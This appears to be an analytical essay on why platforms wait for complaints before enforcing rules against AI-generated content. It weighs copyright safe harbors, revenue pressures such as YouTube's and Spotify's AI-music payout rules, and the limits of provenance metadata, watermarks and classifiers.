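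Lawsuits against companies that supply AI tools are testing the two remaining grounds for contributory liability. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, in May 2026, authors alleged that the company gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA argued that its AI development software had many lawful uses. The judge considered the scripts separately from the rest of the software and found it plausible that they had no lawful use, Frankfurt Kurnit reports. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has cited *Cox* in its defense against Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. A platform with its own generator is more exposed to these claims than one that only hosts uploads.

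The Supreme Court also sent a similar case involving the internet provider Grande Communications Networks back to the Fifth Circuit for reconsideration. Grande asked the Fifth Circuit to rule in its favour outright in its *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court's Decision in Cox Communications* (2026). In their *Supplemental Letter* (2026), the labels accepted that Cox had "upended" the circuit's precedent, but asked the Fifth Circuit to return the case to the trial court.

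The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could restore a broader form of contributory liability or make parts of section 512 mandatory. Outside copyright, the Take It Down Act already requires covered platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery within 48 hours of a valid request.

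## The view that the law rewards waiting

The legal explanation of reactive enforcement starts with the knowledge rule in section 512, under which a platform that searches its uploads must remove any infringement it finds. If it waits instead, it has to remove only the items that someone reports.

Reviewers also create risk when they approve items. A reviewer who checks 1,000 songs and removes 20 has decided to leave 980 up, and each decision may leave a record. Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube continued because YouTube's founders had discussed particular clips in emails. If a moderator hears an AI-generated track and writes "melody close to the original, leave up for now", and the original's owner later sues, that note is better evidence than the owner could have got from a platform that had never reviewed the track.

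Unsettled law adds another reason to wait, because a platform that writes a firm test for AI-generated content may have to defend it or reverse it. If, in 2023, a music service had banned every song from a model trained on unlicensed recordings, musicians could have complained after the 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta that the ban shut out lawful work. If the service had then dropped the ban, record labels could have pointed to the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross in September 2026. Few such complaints would succeed in court, since a platform may generally refuse lawful material, but they would take up staff time and lose the service goodwill. The service can avoid taking a position on training by keeping a general rule against infringement and applying it when somebody complains.

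Some legal advice supports this view. White & Case's *The Cox effect*, a law firm's note for online marketplaces on the 2026 *Cox* ruling, recommends keeping marketing and other routine services "content-neutral and as automated as possible". A company may still have a defence if an algorithm happens to promote an infringing listing, but it may not if an employee picks the listing for promotion. The firm describes a 2025 case in which Pinkfong, the company behind "Baby Shark", sued Alibaba over other merchants' goods. The judge found that Pinkfong had adequately alleged that Alibaba promoted the infringement, partly by giving the merchants "Verified Supplier" status. *Cox* has since made such claims harder to establish, and White & Case considers it an open question whether the same allegations would now be enough. A music service's lawyers might still hesitate to let it certify AI-generated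 tracks as cleared.

White & Case also advises marketplaces to keep answering takedown notices, since a court may infer bad intent if a company stops responding. Mass Law Blog's *Why Bother With the DMCA?* (2026) argues that a provider that does not encourage infringement may now ignore notices too. Doing so is risky for hosts, which still face claims of direct infringement. Under either view, a host has little legal reason to search for infringement that nobody has reported.

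### What waiting and reviewing cost

A comparison of two hypothetical platforms, one that waits for complaints and one that reviews every upload, shows how large the incentive can be. The figures are invented except the damages, which come from the statutory range of $750 to $30,000 per work.

| Cost per upload | Waiting | Reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about 0.5% of uploads, at $5 each | $0.025 | none |
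| Review of each upload | none | $0.05 |
| Wrong removal of 2% of uploads, at $1 each | none | $0.02 |
| A 0.01% chance of paying $750 for an item reviewed and left up | none | $0.075 |
| **Total with the safe harbor** | **$0.025** | **$0.145** |
| Without the safe harbor: 1% of uploads unlawful, a 1% chance of a suit over each, $30,000 in damages | $3.00 | none added |
| **Total without the safe harbor** | **$3.025** | **$0.145** |

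With the safe harbor, reviewing costs almost six times as much as waiting, a difference of $120,000 a day for a platform that receives a million uploads a day. Without it, waiting costs about twenty times as much as reviewing, so the platform would choose to review.

Legal uncertainty affects two costs in the table, wrong removals and the risk on items left up. If the law became perfectly clear and reviewers stopped making mistakes, both costs would disappear, but reviewing would still cost $0.05, twice as much as waiting. Without the safe harbor, waiting becomes expensive even though the law is just as unclear. In this example, then, waiting is cheap because of the safe harbor, not because of uncertainty alone.

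The reversal also depends on the assumption that a platform that never reviewed the upload would owe $30,000, while one that reviewed it and made a mistake would owe only $750. The example gives both platforms the same one-in-10,000 chance of paying. If courts awarded the same amount in both cases, whatever it was, waiting would still be 4.5 cents cheaper. Removing the safe harbor therefore favours review only if review lowers the platform's expected bill, either because courts award less against platforms that tried or because reviewers catch enough unlawful material. At $30,000 per work, a review that halved the chance of paying would reduce expected damages by $1.50 per upload.

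The extra $3 also depends on the assumption that a platform without a safe harbor would be liable for what its users upload, which is less certain after *Cox*. Narrow liability can make waiting the cheaper choice, just as a safe harbor can. If one unlawful upload in 10,000 led to damages, instead of one in 100, waiting would cost 5.5 cents without any safe harbor.

### Why vague law can also cause too much caution

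The table treats uncertainty as a cost of reviewing, but uncertainty can also push a firm to take more care. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, explains why. The standard reference for the result is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

In their model, a firm chooses how much risk to take, *x*. Taking more risk increases both the firm's benefit, B(*x*), and the expected harm to other people, L(*x*). One example is a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The best level of risk for society is where a little more would benefit the railroad exactly as much as it would harm the farmers. If the law sets a clear limit at that level and makes a firm that exceeds it pay for all the harm, the firm stops at the limit.

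Now suppose that the firm must choose before it knows where a court will draw the line. F(*x*) is the chance that the line turns out stricter than the firm's choice, which makes the firm liable. Its expected payoff is:

B(*x*) − F(*x*) × L(*x*)

At the level that is best for society, a small increase in risk changes that payoff by:

[1 − F(*x*)] × L′(*x*) − F′(*x*) × L(*x*)

A prime marks how fast a quantity rises as the firm takes more risk. The first part is positive because the firm may escape liability, so it disregards some of the extra harm and has a reason to take too much risk. The part after the minus sign gives the firm a reason to take too little risk, because slightly more care lowers its chance of paying for all the harm, including harm it would have caused anyway. If this second part is larger, the firm is more careful than is good for society.

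In another invented example, a platform has a 30% chance of being liable for $100,000 of harm, so its expected liability is $30,000. A stricter content rule would cost it $5,000 in lost uploads and prevent only $2,000 of harm, leaving society worse off. But if the rule also cut the chance of liability to 20%, the platform's expected liability would fall to $19,600, and it would adopt the rule. If the chance stayed at 30%, expected liability would fall by only $600. The platform would then reject even a rule that cost $1,000 and prevented $2,000 of harm.

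Calfee and Craswell found that firms can be likely to take too much care even when courts err equally in both directions. This result depends on a jump in what a firm pays once it is found to have broken the law. If a court charges only for the harm beyond what the law would have allowed, a slight violation costs almost nothing, and uncertainty leads only to too little care. American statutory damages for copyright infringement do jump, from nothing to at least $750 per work.

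For a host with a safe harbor, however, the chance of liability for an unreported upload is already close to zero. Extra care can hardly lower it, and looking for violations may raise it. The host therefore has no incentive to be overcautious until a notice arrives. Removing the upload then takes the host from serious exposure to almost none, so it has a strong incentive to delete. A platform can therefore be too relaxed about unreported uploads and too quick to delete reported ones without changing its attitude to risk.

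Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, doubts that the best level of behaviour is a useful benchmark, since for many laws nobody knows what it is. That is surely true of filters for AI-generated music. He instead considers how likely a firm's position is to count as lawful. His simulations suggest, though he acknowledges they do not prove, that clearer law generally leads firms to choose safer positions. This gives some support to the view that unsettled law weakens enforcement, though his model does not include a safe harbor.

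Raskolnikov also expects legal advice about a vague law to become more lenient over time. Lawyers converge on a shared reading of the law, and clients press them to approve cheaper ways of complying. Unless the government intervenes, this repeated pressure gradually makes the accepted reading more lenient. White & Case's advice to keep answering notices is still cautious, but on Raskolnikov's account it would soften if several years passed without a host losing a case.

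A platform could prefer a clear statute and still find waiting the cheapest response until it gets one. Baker and Raskolnikov conclude in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) that legal uncertainty harms firms when enforcement concentrates on the larger departures from what the law requires. Rights holders who choose their lawsuits carefully enforce the law in roughly this way.

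### Steam's refusals and their reversal

Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, at first acted before the law was settled. In mid-2023 an anonymous developer wrote on Reddit that Valve had rejected a game with a few obviously AI-generated images. PC Gamer's *Valve is scrutinizing games with AI assets on Steam* printed the emails, in which Valve wrote that "the legal ownership of such AI-generated art is unclear" and that it would not ship the game unless the developer confirmed owning the rights to everything in the model's training data. Hardly anyone using a commercial image generator could have confirmed that. The developer reworked the images by hand and resubmitted the game, but Valve rejected it again and offered to refund the submission fee.

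Valve told PC Gamer that its review process reflected current copyright law and was "not an added layer of our opinion". But the law did not require the refusals, since no court had clearly held that generative models infringe copyright. The Decoder's *Valve rejects Steam game with AI-generated content* (2023) described the company as "playing defense" until lawmakers decided. Valve didn't confirm or deny the developer's story, and nobody outside the company knows how many games it turned away. It never banned AI content consistently, since some games that openly used AI stayed on sale throughout.

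On January 10, 2024, Valve changed course and announced that it would "release the vast majority of games that use it". Courts had still not settled the training question. Valve had changed what it asked of developers, who no longer had to show that they owned the training data. PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI* describes the new arrangement, which distinguishes two kinds of AI use:

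- **Pre-generated content**, which the developer made with AI before release. The developer discloses it and promises that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing.
- **Live-generated content**, which a model produces while somebody plays. The developer must also explain what guardrails will stop the model from producing illegal material, and players can report failures from inside the game.

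In a statement that Sports Illustrated quoted, Valve apologised for the delay and said it would revisit the decision as the law developed. Developers who had planned their games around the earlier refusals had borne part of the burden of a firm test that did not last.

Steam's reversal does not fit easily with the simple claim that unsettled law makes platforms wait. The training question was open in 2023, when Valve refused the game, and still open in 2024, when it would have accepted it. Calfee and Craswell's model allows both responses. Refusing a game cost Valve little and removed a risk it could not measure. A promise from the developer reduced the same risk at a lower cost, and Valve could keep selling the games.

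A host would probably not have refused in the first place, because it can publish an upload without looking at it. Valve tests every game before release, so it could not easily have claimed ignorance of obviously AI-generated art. It also sells the games it approves, which makes it look less like a company storing files at a user's direction, though Steam does have a form for copyright notices under the DMCA. Once a company has looked at an upload, it has to accept or refuse it, and doubt about rights becomes a reason to refuse.

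Review is also easier for a store. PC Gamer put Steam's releases in 2023 at 14,000, or about 38 a day. Even in the 1990s, Prodigy received more than a thousand times that many messages a day. Each Steam developer has a contract with Valve and has paid a fee, so Valve knows whom to hold responsible for breaking a promise. A video site that asked every anonymous uploader for the same promise would often have nobody worth suing if someone broke it.

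Even so, Steam waits for complaints about content that its reviewers cannot see in advance. Valve's *Content Survey*, the guidance for the form that developers complete, states that reviewers compare a developer's answers with the game and its store page, and check AI-generated content as they would any other. They cannot inspect what a model will later generate during play, so Valve relies on guardrails and player reports for that content. It refuses adults-only games in which a model generates sexual content during play, because it considers the legal and customer risks too great.

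Valve has since narrowed the disclosure rule. In January 2026 it rewrote the form to focus on material that ships with a game and that players see or hear, "such as artwork, sound, narrative, localization", according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve tweak Steam AI disclosure form for developers* (2026). The form no longer focuses on efficiency gains from tools such as coding assistants. A community analysis of 63,600 releases found AI disclosures on 49.9% of games released in October 2026, up from 1.7% in January 2024, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). The rise could reflect growing use of AI, growing willingness to disclose it, or both. Either way, if Valve still made its 2023 demand, it would now be questioning about half the store's new games.

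Reviewing content before release also takes time. Valve aims to test each build within three to five days but was taking up to 12 business days in November 2026, according to VGC's *Steam says it's 'running behind' when reviewing pre-release games* (2026). A social network that held every post that long would lose its users. Dent (2026), in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules*, connects the backlog to a flood of new titles, many of them made with AI. Valve blamed much of the delay on games that fail and need a second review, including some that nobody had ever run through Steam. The backlog therefore shows how long it takes to check everything, but is little guide to how long it takes to check for AI.

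The law does not seem to dictate disclosure either. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) reports that Valve's reviewers check before release whether developers have properly disclosed their AI use, while the rival Epic Games Store showed no comparable disclosure in November 2025. Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, calls Valve's requirement irresponsible and thinks it makes it much harder for developers to succeed. Both stores sell PC games under the same unsettled copyright law, so that law cannot explain the difference between them.

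### Whether looking is still dangerous

Merely checking what users post is no longer a serious threat to a platform's legal protection, which weakens part of the case for waiting. Section 230 shields moderation outside federal intellectual property law, *Athos* does much the same for automated copyright matching, and Article 7 of the Digital Services Act protects voluntary checks in the EU.

These rules protect a platform that searches, but it must still act on what it finds. *Athos* also concerned software, which cannot judge whether a video is licensed or fair use. A human reviewer can, and once a reviewer has made that judgment, the platform will find it harder to deny knowledge. Current law therefore makes automated matching fairly safe for platforms and human judgment somewhat less safe. This is consistent with Spotify's practice of filtering spam in bulk but waiting for complaints about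 cloned voices.

Legal protection for reviewing uploads also does not cover the cost of reviewing them. Even if reviewing carried no legal risk, which would remove the $0.075 for items left up from the table, it would still cost $0.07 per upload, nearly three times as much as waiting. The objection refutes the claim that platforms are afraid to review uploads, but not the simpler claim that they gain nothing legally by doing so.

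If that simpler claim is right, platforms should search more where waiting exposes them to liability, as it does in the EU under Article 17 and the *Russmedia* ruling. They should also respond faster to complaints they can't ignore without risking their legal protection. In an audit of X, copyright complaints did get AI-generated nude images removed, while reports under the site's own nudity policy did not.

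## The view that platforms follow revenue

A second explanation of reactive enforcement is that platforms act when AI-generated content threatens their income and leave it alone while it makes them money. On this view, unsettled law is a secondary cause, or an excuse for a commercial decision. Legal risk does not explain how platforms treat lawful AI-generated content, because no notice or court order requires them to act on it. Yet in 2026, while the main copyright questions were still open, several platforms removed such content, demoted it (recommended it less or not at all), or demonetized it (stopped paying for it).

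### What platforms earn from AI-generated content

A platform spends very little to store another upload, which it can recommend or show advertisements beside. Checking the upload costs money and earns nothing directly.

Many platforms offer their own AI generators, so they can hardly treat AI use as an offence in itself. In Gao and colleagues' sample, 17 of the 40 platforms offered one. Google, which owns YouTube, makes a music generator called Lyria. Social Media Today reports that YouTube has also tested Dream Track, which generates audio for users' clips and draws on samples from popular artists. Spotify kept expanding its AI products while it demoted other people's AI tracks, as ROMBO Magazine's *Spotify Cut 50 Million AI Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) points out.

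The best argument that platforms use unsettled law as an excuse is that they rarely need a legal ruling to act. They can generally refuse or demote lawful material under their own terms, and Valve reversed its policy on AI-generated game art while the law stayed the same. Doubt about copyright may explain why Spotify waits for a singer to complain about a cloned voice, but not why a platform would leave up thousands of near-identical AI-generated videos that its own rules already prohibit.

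If platforms follow revenue, they should tighten enforcement when AI-generated content drives away users, advertisers or suppliers, even if the law has not changed. They should also prefer measures that cost them little, apply rules less strictly to their own AI tools, and respond to large suppliers before small ones. A platform giving up substantial income under no pressure, or a series of changes timed to legal deadlines, would be evidence against the view.

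### Who loses when AI-generated music earns royalties

Music services are a good place to test this, because their payment system turns AI-generated uploads into a dispute between suppliers. A service has a finite pool of revenue for royalties, so whatever goes to fraudulent streams does not reach artists, labels and publishers, as WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains. In simplified form, a track's owner receives:

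R × *s* / S

R is the pool, *s* is the number of plays the track received, and S is the number of plays on the whole service. An AI-generated track that attracts plays increases S, which reduces everyone else's payment. The service still pays out R, so its costs do not change. If fully AI-generated tracks account for a share *a* of all plays and the service stops paying for them, every other payment is multiplied by 1/(1 − *a*).

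In *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), the French streaming service Deezer put AI-generated music at 1% to 3% of streams and said that it had classed 85% of those streams as fraudulent and stopped paying for them. At the top of that range, refusing to pay for any AI-generated music would raise payments for other music by about 3.1%. Most of that gain would come from excluding the fraudulent streams, and excluding the rest would add less than half a percent.

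Record labels still have reason to object, because the share could grow. They also have leverage, because a music service would lose most of its appeal without their catalogues. Universal withdrew its music from TikTok for about three months in early 2024, partly over AI-generated recordings.

### YouTube's payment rule and its removal of 16 channels

On December 4, 2026, YouTube announced that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from the money that subscribers pay for YouTube Music and YouTube Premium. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business dealings over recorded music, explained in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) that this money "should benefit the people who make the music". He also described the music industry as one of the company's biggest partners. The tracks stay on the site and can still earn advertising revenue if they meet YouTube's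 originality rules. Musicians who use AI only as an aid keep their subscription royalties.

Music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to make this change and had pressed Spotify to do the same, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'* (Constantin, 2026). *YouTube Cuts AI Music Royalties, Adds Voice Clone Detector* (Houghton, 2026) reports that all three major label groups took part. Diab told the *Financial Times* that low-effort music was "pulling market share and money away from human artists". He also said that the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far, and declined to say how much AI-generated music YouTube carries. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025.

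Of the 2026 measures, YouTube's exclusion of fully AI-generated music from subscription payouts fits the revenue view best. Suppliers asked for it, no new law required it, and it cost YouTube little. Boles (2026), in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, calls it the cheapest option the company had, because its 150 million subscribers never joined for AI tracks. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, thinks YouTube needs good relations with the music industry to remain a leading place to promote music. YouTube also kept its own share of the advertising income from AI-generated tracks, though Diab told Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, that these tracks can earn advertising revenue but cannot draw on the shared pool that pays human artists.

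The labels had not left YouTube, however, and by Diab's account they had not yet lost much money either. The revenue view therefore has to count losses that a platform only expects. That is reasonable, since companies plan ahead, but it makes the view harder to disprove, because one can almost always find somebody who might have left.

YouTube's removals in January 2026 are harder to interpret. The company terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion lifetime views, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) describes the policy YouTube used, renamed "inauthentic content", as a rule against mass-produced, templated videos with no human creative input. Neither account mentions a lawsuit, an advertiser boycott or a loss of viewers beforehand. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had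 made tackling low-quality AI content one of the company's priorities at the start of the year.

YouTube gave up advertising space by removing popular channels, but the loss was small for a company of its size. At an assumed $5 per thousand views, the channels' 4.7 billion views would have brought in $23.5 million in advertising over their entire existence, about 0.3% of what YouTube paid the music industry in one year. The removals can still fit the revenue view, because YouTube could easily have judged that the channels put off enough viewers or advertisers to offset the loss, though it has published nothing that would show this.

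On July 16, YouTube clarified which videos may not earn money under the same policy. The rules apply to members of YouTube's Partner Program, who receive a share of advertising and subscription revenue, according to The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026). They make it harder for channels to earn from repetitive AI-generated videos, emotionally manipulative content, or AI avatars that discuss sensitive topics, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). Many advertisers would avoid such content, but there is no public evidence that advertisers asked for the change. The events of 2026 offer less evidence of pressure from advertisers than of the other two pressures in the revenue view.

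### Demotion on LinkedIn and Snapchat

On July 30, LinkedIn added a button that lets users report a post because it "seems like AI slop". It also began using classifiers to identify such posts and recommend them less. At the same time, according to Compare the Cloud, LinkedIn replaced its AI tool for enhancing posts with a proofreader meant to preserve the user's voice. If LinkedIn had simply been protecting its AI products, it would have kept the tool. Its decision makes more sense if members' irritation had become a bigger commercial problem than the tool was worth, and the new button suggests that the company took that irritation seriously.

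On August 2, Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of short videos. Videos that users edit or enhance with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible and carry a marker showing AI use. Snapchat may be favouring its own tools, or it may be distinguishing between editing a video and generating one from nothing. Its treatment of videos edited with a competitor's AI tool would help show which, but neither Gupta nor Compare the Cloud describes it. They also give no figures for how many posts or videos the two companies demoted, so outsiders cannot work out what the measures cost.

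### Mass uploads on Deezer and Spotify

Deezer estimated in April 2025 that 18% of its daily uploads, or about 20,000 tracks, were AI-generated. A year later it was receiving almost 75,000 such tracks a day, 44% of the total. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that the share had passed half by July 2026.

Few people listen to these tracks, but they are useful for fraud. A fraudster who has bots play one song a million times is easy to notice. If the fraudster instead generates 10,000 songs and has bots play each one 100 times, the total is the same and no single song stands out. Spotify pays nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 streams, so none of these 10,000 songs would earn anything there. Spotify describes this threshold as a defence against paying for AI-generated tracks.

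Deezer has detected and tagged AI-generated music since 2025, and keeps it out of recommendations. The company reported that it had excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations and tagged over 14 million albums (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). It promised to add a setting by the end of the year that would let listeners remove such music from their search results, citing a better experience for users. In July it had also announced that it would delete tracks connected with fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months.

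When Spotify announced a spam filter in September 2025, it wrote that its annual payouts had grown from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, and that "big payouts entice bad actors". The 75 million tracks it later removed had broken its rules seriously or repeatedly, as Paul reported. Spotify chose the 50 million tracks it dropped from recommendations partly by what listeners skipped, ignored or said they did not want to hear. Demoting fully AI-generated music cost the company little, because such music attracted what Spotify executive Sam Duboff called "really a small percentage of streams", according to eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown*.

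Fraud is a poor test of the revenue view, though, because it involves no legal uncertainty. Bot plays clearly break the rules, so a platform that waited to act only when the law was unclear would also look for them.

Spotify's treatment of AI-generated artists is a better test. In August 2025, Michigan Public noted that the Velvet Sundown, an act whose singer is not a real person, still had an active profile and had just released another album. The profile did not imitate an existing artist, so it broke no rule, and Spotify's personalised playlists could include its songs without any warning. A year later, Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles whose public identity appears to be AI-generated, and said that it would leave such profiles out of recommendations by default. Recommending such acts was still legal. Spotify said that listeners "don't like seeing an artist profile that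 seems human" and then learning that it is not. Its reviewers were to start with profiles above a certain audience size, so they would look for AI personas before anyone complained about a particular one.

### Why platforms demote or stop paying before they remove

The table compares how four services treat fully AI-generated music under the policies they had announced by early December 2026.

| Service | Does it stay up? | Does the service recommend it? | Does it earn money? |
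|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Yes | Yes, but less if it is low quality | Advertising revenue only |
| Spotify | Yes, unless it breaks rules on spam or impersonation | Not if it is spam or comes from an AI persona | Yes, for legitimate streams above the threshold |
| Deezer | Yes, unless it is linked to fraud or goes unplayed for months | No | Yes, except for fraudulent streams |
| Tidal | No, from December 9 | No | No |

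A service can demote a track or stop paying for it once it decides that the track is fully AI-generated or spam under its own rules, without deciding whether the melody infringes copyright or whether a singer agreed to the use of her voice. These measures therefore avoid the legal risk of judging whether an item infringes.

Mistakes do less harm too, because fans can still find a wrongly demoted song by searching, whereas a musician whose song is wrongly removed loses the whole audience. The service also keeps anything that might become popular. Diab told Flynn that YouTube prefers to set limits "while allowing potentially new things to grow", and YouTube has left open the possibility of putting a fully AI-generated song on one of its own playlists. Boles points out that cutting payment takes away the main reason to upload thousands of tracks while leaving each track available to anyone who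 wants it.

Tidal's ban shows that services can remove lawful AI-generated music if they wish. Tidal had already stopped paying for such music, then reported that 43% of the tracks it received over 90 days were wholly AI-made. The choice between demotion and removal is therefore largely commercial, though the law affects the burden of each option. The difference in burden is smaller in the EU than in the US, because the Digital Services Act generally requires a host to give an uploader reasons for demoting or demonetizing content that breaks its terms, as it does for removal.

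These measures do little for someone whose voice an AI model has copied, because a fake song can still mislead listeners even if it earns no subscription royalties. YouTube began rolling out its singing-voice detector for that problem on the day it announced the payment rule, but artists who enrol still have to request removal themselves. Boles expects some uploaders to get around the payment rule by adding a human vocal or a sampled instrument, so that their tracks no longer count as fully AI-generated.

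### User protection, label laws and licensing talks

Platforms explain most of these steps as protection for users, and there is evidence that users want them. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% of 9,000 people surveyed in eight countries thought all AI music should be labeled. Among streaming users, 72% wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music. Deezer commissioned the survey and promotes itself as the service that filters such music, so it had an interest in the result.

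Protecting users and protecting revenue usually lead to the same decision, because a listener who dislikes what a service recommends may cancel. We can tell the two motives apart only when they conflict. YouTube's payment rule is one such case, because it changes who gets paid but doesn't itself change what people hear. Musicians gain from it, and listeners gain only if they care where their subscription money goes. Deezer's search filter looks like another case, because it doesn't cover the AI-assisted songs that people in the survey also wanted labelled. But Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says such songs are harder to detect, which is a technical reason for leaving them out (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter*, 2026).

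A competing explanation is that platforms were preparing for labelling laws. The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026, the day Snapchat's rule began and three days after LinkedIn's. Gupta explains that businesses reaching EU users must disclose AI-generated advertisements and deepfakes or risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Preparation for these laws explains some measures well, such as Meta's automatic labelling of AI-generated advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which began on June 1, and the panel Google added on July 9 to show how an advertisement was made. It explains demotion less well, since a duty to label a video does not require a platform to stop recommending it. The law may have helped indirectly, because a company that builds a detector for labelling can also use it for demotion at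 little extra cost. Article 50 also does not cover who receives YouTube's subscription royalties.

Others might see the payment rule as part of YouTube's licensing relationship with record companies. This is mostly a more specific form of the revenue view, since the companies are suppliers, but it gives unsettled law a larger role. YouTube needs the labels' permission to carry their music and their cooperation on AI products. It set up an AI music incubator with Universal in 2023, according to Engadget's *YouTube wants to benefit from AI-generated music without the copyright headaches*. Independent artists have meanwhile sued Google over claims that it trained a version of Lyria on music from YouTube, and Universal has sued the distributor DistroKid over AI-generated uploads. Uncertainty about how courts will decide such cases makes a label's goodwill more valuable to a platform. The law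 could therefore have influenced YouTube's decision through negotiation, even though no rule required it. The terms of those negotiations are private, so the public record does not show how much the threat of litigation mattered.

Artists without that bargaining power have had less success. BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) reports that some illustrators and painters have cut back on the two platforms, or considered leaving, over AI-generated copies of their work and proposed changes to the terms of Meta, which owns both. Matty Burnham, a British watercolour artist, found fake profiles selling AI versions of his paintings. He says such accounts have hundreds of thousands of followers and "monetize Facebook". The article is based on interviews with just over a dozen artists, so it cannot show how many have left. On the revenue view, Meta has little reason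 to respond until enough artists leave for their followers to notice, whereas three record companies can easily coordinate a threat to leave.

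## The view that platforms cannot tell what breaks the rules

Meta may have little commercial reason to search for AI copies of Matty Burnham's watercolours, and it may also be unable to find them. On this third view, platforms wait for complaints because they can rarely tell from an uploaded file whether it breaks a rule, while the person complaining often knows.

People often confuse recognising that a generative model made a file with recognising that the file is unlawful or against the platform's rules. Jorja Smith's label, for instance, objects even to the version of "I Run" with a human singer. Plenty of AI-generated images break no rule, while a genuine photograph can support a false story if someone shares it with the wrong date, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *WildAIGC-Bench*.

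Detecting AI-generated content is the same task as detecting a violation only when the rule concerns AI use itself. Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated answers, Tidal's ban on AI-generated music and the various disclosure rules all depend on origin, so a good detector is nearly enough to tell whether a post breaks them. A detector helps much less under the most common approach, which is to apply existing bans on impersonation, scams and infringement to AI-generated content.

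### What each tool can establish

Provenance metadata is a signed record of how a file was made. A generator, camera or editing program that follows the C2PA standard attaches statements about the file's history, including any use of AI, and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. It signs this record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash. Even a trivial change to the contents produces a different hash, so a mismatch reveals tampering.

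According to C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, the check confirms who signed the record and that it is intact, but not that its statements are true. People can also remove the record, and it is often lost by accident, so its absence proves almost nothing. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, format changes and screenshots can all destroy the record.

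A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive some changes that destroy metadata, though it carries less information. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version for text. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, and normally the choice between them is random. With the watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can calculate how likely it is that the model chose the words. Confidence grows with the length of the passage and is lower for facts and code, which leave less choice of wording.

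A match shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. The key cannot detect output from other companies' models, so a platform would need access to many separate detectors. Anthropic still limits access to its detector to selected organisations, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, looked for detection tools from 13 AI companies. Seven appeared to have no public tool, and only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its own generator.

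Classifiers don't need the generator's maker to cooperate. A classifier learns statistical differences between human and AI-made examples. Deezer's published method, for example, looks for regularly spaced peaks in a recording's frequencies, which many music generators leave behind. The classifier then gives each new file a score, which is an estimate of its origin with no record to back it up. The operator chooses the score above which a file counts as AI-made. A lower cut-off catches more AI content but also leads to more false accusations.

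Content ID, YouTube's matching system, compares new uploads with copyright owners' reference files before publication and also scans older videos, according to YouTube's operations guide. Each owner decides in advance what happens when a video matches. YouTube's *How Content ID works* lists three options: blocking the video, running advertisements beside it, or tracking its audience.

Hash matching works similarly for known images. Once someone has identified a picture as a non-consensual sexual deepfake, for example, a platform can add its hash to a list and check later uploads against it. A cryptographic hash would no longer match after the smallest change to the picture, so platforms generally use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses an image.

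### Why copies are easier to find than new items

Matching systems can only detect copies of material already in their database. They miss a song newly generated in a singer's cloned voice or a new deepfake of a private person, so the platform still depends on someone to find and report the first copy. Once that copy is in the database, the platform can block hundreds of further uploads without asking the victim to report each one.

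YouTube's singing-voice detector extends matching from recordings to voices. It could in principle find a new song that no one has reported, but only if it imitates a singer who has enrolled. A match shows only that the voice sounds like that singer's.

Even an exact match does not settle whether a video infringes copyright, as the court recognised in *Athos*. YouTube gives the example of one minute of a pop song playing in a video of a dancing baby and in a recorded university lecture on copyright law. Content ID may treat the two videos identically, even if only one is fair use. The software cannot recognise parody or teaching, so YouTube lets owners use length as a rough substitute, for instance by blocking only videos with more than a minute of a song. According to YouTube's guidance, courts decide fair use on the facts of each case, and the EU has a narrower list of exceptions. The same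 file can therefore be lawful in one country and infringing in another.

Evidence of a licence or consent is usually in contracts and messages. Metadata could include some of it. C2PA records can state who made a file and whether they permit AI training on it, and a music generator could perhaps add a statement that a singer had agreed to the use of her voice. The platform would still have to trust whoever signed the statement, or check it against a register that the singer controlled. A more accurate detector would not help, because the missing facts are outside the file.

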